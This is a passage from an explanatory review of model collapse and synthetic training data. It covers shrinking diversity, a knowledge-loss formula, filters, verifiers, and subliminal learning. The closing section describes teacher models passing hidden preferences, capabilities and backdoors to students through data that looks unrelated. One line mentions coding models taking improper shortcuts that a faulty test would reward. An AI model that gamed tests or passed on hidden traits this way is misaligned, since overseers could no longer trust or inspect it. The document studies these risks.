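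Other kinds of damage can also come quickly. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) agree that variance shrinks too slowly to matter in most applications. But when they repeatedly trained image generators on the generators' own output, the models produced new images at first and could only copy their training images after several generations. The generated images had gathered into tight clusters, which made them easier to memorize even though their overall spread had changed little.

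Jarvis and colleagues make a similar point about language. They think the main danger is that models will become narrow, rather than that they will produce gibberish. Languages, dialects and viewpoints that are uncommon online are among the first to disappear from the data, and the people affected often have the least money to collect more data. This narrowing seems more plausible than the failure of all future models, and average error would be a poor way to detect it.

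### One round at a larger scale

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic training in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rephrased, and "textbooks" that a model had written from keywords or outlines.

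| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Only rephrased text | No faster to train |
| One third rephrased text | Reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Only textbooks | Notably worse |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

A plausible explanation is that a rephrased page keeps information from its human source, while a textbook written from keywords depends mostly on what the model has already learned. Rephrasing is like an agent summarising a log it can read, whereas writing from keywords is like an agent describing the log from memory.

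Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated high shares of synthetic text less well than smaller ones, and that text from more capable generators was not necessarily better to train on. They measured how well the models predicted human text on average, so the models could have lost rare facts without much effect on the results.

They call their evidence on model collapse mixed. It covers only one round of training on synthetic data, and collapse builds up over several. Yarin Gal, one of Shumailov's co-authors, stresses this distinction in the *Communications of the ACM* article "The Collapse of GPT". A model that uses synthetic data once, for example to supplement scarce medical images, is not in danger of collapse in this sense. The textbook results show that a single round can still make a model worse.

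### How a population loses a skill

Cultural evolution has its own theory of how repeated copying destroys knowledge. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most copies fall short, but a few learners do better than the person they copied. In the standard form of the model, average skill changes in each generation by

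−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Here *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* is how much copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. A larger population makes more attempts, so its best copy is likely to be better. If *α* is five times *β*, the skill improves in populations of at least 84 learners and declines in smaller ones. Henrich used the model to explain how the small, isolated population of Tasmania could have lost complex skills without any change in its environment.

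Le compares this to model collapse, since both involve imperfect copies of something that is still true. The comparison is limited because Henrich's learners pick out the best performer, which lets skill grow, whereas training a model on a random sample of another's output involves no such selection. The resulting losses of information are closer to genetic drift, in which rare gene variants disappear from a small population by chance. Fresh data acts like migration, which brings lost variants back.

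### A formula for loss and staleness

Le combines this kind of loss with Rogers' problem of outdated copies. Consider one piece of knowledge, such as a word or the city where someone lives. A new model can learn it in two ways:

- It appears in the fresh data, with probability *φ*.
- If it doesn't, the model may still learn it from the previous model's output. The previous model must have known it, which has probability *qₜ*. Copying must also preserve it, with probability *σ*, the copying fidelity. And it must still be true, with probability 1 − *u*, where *u* is the chance that it changed between generations.

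The share of knowledge that the next model holds is therefore

*qₜ*₊₁ = *φ* + (1 − *φ*)*σ*(1 − *u*)*qₜ*,

and in the long run it settles at

*q*\* = *φ*/[1 − (1 − *φ*)*σ*(1 − *u*)].

Suppose fresh data supplies 30% of what a model should know (*φ* = 0.3), and copying preserves 90% of what the previous model knew of the rest (*σ* = 0.9). If no facts change, the share that each new model knows settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or 81%. If 10% of facts change between generations, it settles at 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 69%.

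The lineage lacks 19% of the knowledge in both worlds, but in the changing world it also gives answers that used to be correct for another 12%. Better copying reduces the amount of missing knowledge, but it also preserves outdated answers. Only fresh data corrects both problems, and without any, *q*\* falls to zero unless copying is perfect and nothing changes.

*φ* is not the same as the share of training text that is fresh, because common facts appear even in a small amount of text and rare ones may be missing from a large amount. In one of Le's experiments, text that was 10% fresh supplied 15% of the rare words, and text that was 50% fresh supplied 60%.

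### Lineages trained on two books

Le first tested the idea on trigram models, which choose each word based on the two words before it. Each lineage started with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick* and ran for 12 generations. The table shows the results for Darwin. Rare words are those outside the 1,000 most frequent.

| Training data in each generation | Rare words still in the training text | Perplexity on human text, relative to the start |
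|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All past data kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

A calculation based only on random sampling of words predicted the share of surviving rare words to within three percentage points in every generation. This close match is not very surprising, because a trigram model does little more than reproduce word frequencies, but it shows that sampling alone can eliminate most rare vocabulary in a few generations. In the last row, the original text stayed in the training data, so every word survived, yet the model still became worse at predicting human writing. Word survival is therefore an incomplete measure.

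Le then used OPT-125m and Wikipedia text, as Shumailov and colleagues had, but sampled the output at random instead of searching for probable continuations. Each generation started again from Meta's released weights. After ten generations on synthetic text alone, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102. 59% of rare words remained, compared with the 33% expected from random sampling, apparently because the released weights kept supplying words that had disappeared from the training text. With 30% fresh data, perplexity levelled off at 56 and 81% of rare words remained.

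### Facts that change

To study outdated knowledge, Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. Between generations, each person moved with probability *u*, and the fresh text gave the new city. In each generation, some lineages restarted from the released weights, while others continued training from the previous model's weights. The table shows accuracy when 30% of the text was fresh, with the share of outdated answers in brackets.

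| Chance that a fact changes | Restarted weights | Inherited weights | Only fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

In the unchanging world, models with inherited weights did better than even models trained only on fresh data, because they could add each generation's facts to what they already knew. As people moved more often, remembering old facts led to errors. Models with inherited weights gave more correct answers than restarted models at every rate of change, but they also gave more than twice as many outdated answers.

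Le estimated *φ* and *σ* from restarted lineages in the unchanging world, then used the formula to predict accuracy when facts changed. For people mentioned a moderate number of times, the predictions were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. The formula didn't work for the people mentioned most often, because models rarely forgot them, or for inherited weights, which store knowledge outside the text being copied.

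Even when nothing the models learn becomes false, inheriting weights isn't always an advantage. Le also trained lineages on abstracts of research papers from 2023 to 2026, again with 30% fresh text. Restarted models typically gave rare words about 38% less probability than models trained only on fresh abstracts did, and models with inherited weights gave them about 56% less. The released weights already contained useful knowledge of English, which repeated training gradually reduced. They contained nothing about the invented people, so models in that experiment lost little by moving away from them.

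Replacing the abstracts with newer ones in each generation made little further difference. New papers introduce new words but rarely make old sentences false. Outdated copies are more likely to cause errors about prices, office-holders and software versions than about general vocabulary.

These models are tiny by current standards, and most of Le's conditions had only three to five runs. Real facts are also connected to each other, so a large model may be able to infer one it has rarely seen. The experiments are good evidence that loss and staleness are separate processes, but not a basis for estimating how much of either to expect in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

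### Structure that rises and then falls

A purely statistical account predicts that rare content will disappear, but gives little indication of which parts of a language will change first. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu looked for an answer in research on how languages change as people learn them from each other. They trained LLaMA-2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, for ten generations, each time fine-tuning the original model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. The results here are for unfiltered output.

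One score measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another would raise the score if both named the giver, the gift and the recipient in the same order. In LLaMA-2's lineage, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Scores on a test of whether the model could understand new combinations of familiar parts followed the same pattern, rising from 0.34 to 0.39 and then falling to 0.21.

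Theories of language evolution offer an explanation. Learners find regular patterns easier to pick up, so a language at first becomes more orderly as it is passed on. But if nobody has to communicate with the language, it keeps getting simpler until it can no longer express important distinctions. This happened to the agents that described coloured shapes with made-up words, which came to use the same word for different things.

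The initial rise might reflect the removal of messy text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started another lineage with artificial text that was already perfectly regular. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. Such a small rise is weak evidence against the messy-text explanation. The later fall is much clearer, and the two lineages ended at similar scores (0.31 and 0.33), as expected if both were converging to the model's prior.

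Rare grammatical constructions also lost more diversity than common ones. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, survived for an average of 4.2 generations, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Rare irregular verbs became regular early. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" largely survived.

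Frequency explains much of this order, since rhetorical questions and "wrung" are both uncommon. The sampling method also removed the least likely words at every step, which would speed up their loss. The cultural account adds a direction of change, since a more regular form replaced "wrung", as might happen among people learning a language. Statistical theories of collapse are also compatible with the early rise in structure, but they give no particular reason to expect it.

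Collapse may not always follow. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simplified neural networks in which generations trained on each other's output can settle on well-structured data and stay there. It is unclear whether this carries over to language models, which are much more complex. For developers, the more immediate problem is that a lineage can look better before it gets worse. LLaMA-2's lineage improved in structure and in its handling of new combinations up to the third generation, even though rare verb forms were already disappearing.

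## Choosing which synthetic data to keep

In most of the lineages described so far, each model trained on the previous model's unfiltered output. Developers usually generate more text than they need and keep only part of it. Their filter determines what the next model copies, so it is a transmission rule. Le proposes classifying filters the way researchers classify the social learning strategies of people and animals.

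### Three kinds of filter

A conformist filter keeps text that resembles what is already common. For example, a developer generates 8,000 passages, has a model calculate how probable each one is, and keeps the 4,000 most probable. This adds no information about the world, and it tends to discard passages with unusual words.

A payoff-biased filter keeps whatever scores best. A developer might generate ten answers to each question, have a reward model (a model trained to predict people's ratings) score them, and train on the best. This can improve average quality if the score measures quality. It also reduces variety, because the next model is trained only on the top-scoring answers.

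A critical filter tests each output against external evidence and discards or replaces those that fail, as a critical learner does with a copied answer. For example, a developer can run generated code or compare a calculated result with a known answer.

Some filters are hard to classify. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu had a larger model score each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was free of contradictions, and whether its meaning survived summarizing. They kept the highest-scoring passages, which makes this a payoff-biased filter. It is also a kind of test, but it doesn't check passages against facts about the world, so a coherent article about a nonexistent town would pass. If the scoring model simply gave higher scores to text like its own, the filter would be conformist.

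To check for this last problem, the researchers repeated the experiment with a scoring model from another family and got nearly the same results. Scores were only weakly correlated with how closely a passage resembled the scoring model's own text (0.23 for the first model and 0.11 for the second). "Payoff-biased" is therefore probably the best label.

### What conformist filters lose

Le tested the conformist filter with 8,000 passages on OPT-125m. After ten generations, lineages that kept the most probable half had 5% of their rare words left, compared with 57% for lineages that kept a random half. The first group's output also became much more repetitive, with 267 different three-word sequences per thousand words instead of 940.

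A modest bias in the filter can remove most uses of a rare word within a few generations. Suppose an average passage has a 50% chance of passing the filter, but a passage with the rare word has a 20% chance. The word's frequency then falls to 40% of its previous level in each generation, and to about 6% of its original level after three.

Le also compared several filters on the simple word-by-word models trained on Darwin's book. The table shows the results after twelve generations without fresh data.

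| What the filter kept | Rare words left | Perplexity on human text, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 7.7 times |
| A random half | 20% | 7.7 times |
| Text most probable under the model itself | 24% | 7.9 times |
| Text most probable under a model of human writing | 2% | 11.2 times |
| Text sharing most word sequences with human writing | 3% | 107.5 times |
| Text with the most rare words | 56% | 12.3 times |

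The two filters that selected for resemblance to human writing lost almost all the rare words, presumably because the sentences that best match human text are usually made of its most common phrases. A filter that favoured rare words kept many more of them, but the models became worse at predicting human text than with no filter. Badly formed sentences are also unusual, so this filter kept errors along with the rare words.

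The way a model chooses its words can also act as a conformist filter. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained lineages of GPT-2 on their own output, using six ways of generating text. Over nine generations, perplexity rose from 29 to about 80 when the models always searched for the most probable text, and to between 45 and 59 when they chose words with some randomness. The gap was even larger with SmolLM2, another small model.

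*FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that ignores any word to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, so training concentrates on words the model finds harder to predict. Models trained this way could train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed. But in a simulation with bell curves, a threshold of 0.85 slowed the loss of variety, while 0.80 could make the curve spread without limit. Le's rare-word filter carries the same risk, because moving a model away from common text doesn't necessarily move it towards correct text.

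### A filter that preserved structure

Guo and colleagues compared lineages of LLaMA-2 under three conditions: keeping all passages, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% with the best scores. The first two rows of the table show consistency of grammar and understanding of new combinations, the two measures that earlier rose and then fell. The third row shows the share of verbs with regular forms, which increases as irregular forms such as "wrung" disappear.

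| Measure | Original text | No filter | Random 70% | Best-scoring 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent grammar | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| New combinations | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Regular verb forms | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The filtered and unfiltered columns are for the tenth generation. Discarding passages at random made no significant difference, as in Le's experiments. Selecting by score kept the first two measures above their starting level but only slowed the loss of irregular verbs.

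Guo and colleagues conclude that structure survives when text has to communicate something. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the scoring model also brought in what it had learned from its own training data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show whether the passages stayed true.

### Why a detector of machine text can help

Le's results seem to conflict with those of Drayson and colleagues, who found that filtering by resemblance to human writing can prevent collapse. They trained a detector on labelled examples of human text and the output of 27 language models. They used it to estimate how likely each passage in a mixed pool was to be machine-written, and were more likely to select passages that looked human for training. When half of the pool was human text, models trained on the selected passages did better than models trained on the whole pool,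 and also better than models trained on only the human half.

Le suggests that Drayson and colleagues' detector is closer to an anti-conformist filter, because it penalizes patterns that models overuse. The pool's contents probably matter at least as much. Le's filters chose from synthetic text alone, whereas the detector could find the human passages in its pool and give them more weight.

The detector was 86% accurate on unfamiliar subjects and an unfamiliar model. If it is equally accurate on human and machine text, keeping only what it labels human would raise the human share of a pool from 50% to 86%. A pool that starts with 5% human text would reach only 24%, because the mislabeled machine text would outnumber the human text. Filtering can't add human text to a pool that has none. Drayson and colleagues' models were small, and a detector may do worse on the output of current ones.

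### What a verifier adds

A verifier judges whether an output is correct, which neither likelihood nor human style can establish. Suppose a generator's answers are right with probability *a*, and a verifier accepts a share *g* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is

*ag*/[*ag* + (1 − *a*)*b*].

If the generator is right 70% of the time, and the verifier rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, 92% of the accepted answers are right (0.665/(0.665 + 0.06)). Adding a second verifier with the same error rates would raise this to 98% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

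However, a verifier may share some of the generator's mistakes. Suppose it accepts 95% of these shared mistakes, just as it does right answers, but still accepts only 20% of the generator's other mistakes.

| Share of the generator's mistakes that the verifier shares | Accuracy of what passes |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 75% | 74% |
| All | 70% |

In the last row, the verifier discards 5% of the answers without improving the data. Developers should therefore measure a verifier's error rates on the output of the generator they plan to use. A verifier that catches 80% of one model's mistakes may catch far fewer of another's.

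In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested how much a verifier can help. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices and had it generate 50 candidate answers for each matrix. The model often produced a good answer but failed to rank it first. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most likely was that close for only 19.2%.

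New models trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the original model, even though they had 50 times as much data. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Verifiers that accepted every right answer but also some wrong ones helped less. When the verifier accepted slightly more than half of the wrong answers, the new models roughly matched the original.

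Feng and colleagues also proved a more striking result for a problem with two possible labels and unlimited data. The trained model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

1/(1 + *b*/*g*),

and always wrong if it is above. This threshold is the point where half of the accepted labels are right. For the first verifier in the example it is 83%, so even a very poor generator would be good enough.

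*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) points out that this analysis treats the generator's mistakes as random noise in the labels. Random mistakes cancel out with enough examples, but systematic mistakes that the verifier accepts remain.

A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and selected some of them for training. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. When Llama-2 selected the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability, the model trained on them did better than the original.

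Llama-2's success looks surprising given Le's results, because selecting by probability is a conformist filter. But the experiment covered only one round, and the generator was summarizing human-written articles, many of which it had not trained on. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to pick examples that were easy to learn. They also measured success by counting the words a summary shared with a human one, which is a poor measure of rare content. A filter that helps in one round can therefore still do damage over ten.

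### Where repeated verification leads

Yi and colleagues studied a repeated cycle in which a model generates data, a verifier filters it, and the model trains on what passes. In their linear regression model, the verifier has its own estimate of the answer and accepts any data point close enough to that estimate. Its only output is whether it accepts each point.

In the short run, the verifier removes some of the random error the model picked up from its limited original data. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's belief, even if that belief is wrong. Each round shrinks the model's expected distance from that belief, apart from sampling noise that disappears as the number of verified examples grows.

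Suppose the true value is 100, the verifier's estimate is 103, the model's initial estimate is 90, and each round halves the gap between the two estimates.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 96.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 99.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 101.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 102.6 | 2.6 |
| Long run | 103 | 3 |

The model is most accurate after the second round, then gets worse as it approaches the verifier's mistake. It still ends up more accurate than it started because the verifier was closer to the truth than the model was at the start. A stricter verifier gets the model to 103 sooner but doesn't change where it ends up. To know when to stop, a developer would need a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the verifier.

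An experiment with handwritten digits provides evidence for the early gains. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the 10% of images it rated most realistic for each digit. On a standard measure of distance from real images, the best generator scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Retraining without a verifier made the images much worse, and with weaker verifiers the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

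The verifier had seen far more real images than the generator, and its decisions passed on some of that information. Le likewise argues that all successful remedies for model collapse bring in information from outside the lineage. A verifier is an indirect source of fresh data, and it too can become outdated.

Real-world tests, such as running code, are less likely to have a bias like the one in the table, but they check only what someone thought to test. If a test suite doesn't include an empty file, code that crashes on empty files will pass. In Vaid's coding experiments the visible test was itself faulty, so filtering by it would have kept the improper shortcuts and removed every correct solution.

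### When stricter checking makes things worse

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can increase a model's prediction error if a developer sets it too strictly. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed linear regression with a verifier that compares each answer with the correct one and accepts those within a chosen distance. A smaller distance makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, prediction error first fell and then rose as the verifier became stricter. Errors in the fixed parameters kept disturbing the estimates, and averaging them out took many examples.

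Some randomness in generation can also help. Suppose the correct answer is 100, the generator's answers average 104, and the verifier accepts anything from 99 to 101. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, about 0.14% pass. With a standard deviation of 4, 12% pass, and those that pass average close to 100. With a standard deviation of 40, 2% pass. Sheen and Zhou similarly found the lowest error at a moderate level of noise.

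When the generator's answers vary little, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions that the model already answers well, and training on them teaches it little. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones correctly. A perfect verifier would remove every wrong answer, but about 99% of the remaining answers would be to easy questions.

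Developers can counter this by generating more answers to hard questions or keeping a fixed number of answers per question. Yi and colleagues selected images separately for each digit for this reason. But no filter can help with a question the generator never gets right, so someone has to supply the answer.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

All of these filters judge what an output contains or how well it scores. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

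1. Instructions tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student" model trains on the rest, without seeing the instructions.

The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. A person could read every line of the training data without finding a reference to cats.

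The data differs slightly from what a teacher without the preference would have written. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different next tokens. Ignoring those positions during training mostly removed the effect. The paper also describes evidence that the teacher's instructions act like a fixed push on the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar push to imitate the numbers. If the two models have the same starting weights, that push also makes the student favour cats.

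This explains why transfer usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated models, and found no transfer in either direction. Qwen students named tigers 8.4% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers, and 2.6% afterward. A shared base may not always be necessary, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found some transfer between different small models. This transfer was often strongest after long training that also made the student somewhat worse at predicting text.

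Sharing a base model isn't always enough for a student to pick up a teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, and as much as 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. That result came from testing with the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) used in training. With no system prompt, the same student named wolves only 12.9% of the time. The effect was weaker when LoRA trained very few or very many additional weights, and it disappeared when training updated the whole model.

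Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA. That conclusion is too broad, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also reports transfer when training updated all the weights. That paper's detailed experiments mostly used small models that had not learned to follow instructions, so both papers may be right about the models they tested. It is still uncertain how much of a trait passes on when a large commercial model is trained.

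A model can also pass on its traits through the scores it gives. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a model with a hidden preference scored a student's answers, and training then made high-scoring answers more likely. The student acquired the preference although it learned only from the scores. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the differences between this judge's scores and those of other judges, and they detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. A payoff-biased filter can therefore pass on traits of the scoring model, even if that model writes none of the training data.

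Checking that answers are correct doesn't rule out a student picking up a trait from its teacher. There are many correct ways to write a program, and the teacher's choice among them may carry the trait. Kim and Choi report that students have acquired traits from a teacher's code even after filtering. Lineages of models are especially at risk, because developers often train each new version from the same base model as the version that wrote its training data.

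Most of these experiments concern preferences for animals or colours, so they don't show how often factual mistakes spread this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions studies in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) passed from teacher to student.

Using a teacher and a judge from a different model family than the student should reduce the risk. Developers also need to test the student with and without the system prompt used in training. Testing only for the teacher's known traits may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up related ones, such as a preference for a similar colour. Developers can also examine how training changed the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* used this method to identify acquired traits without access to the training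 data.
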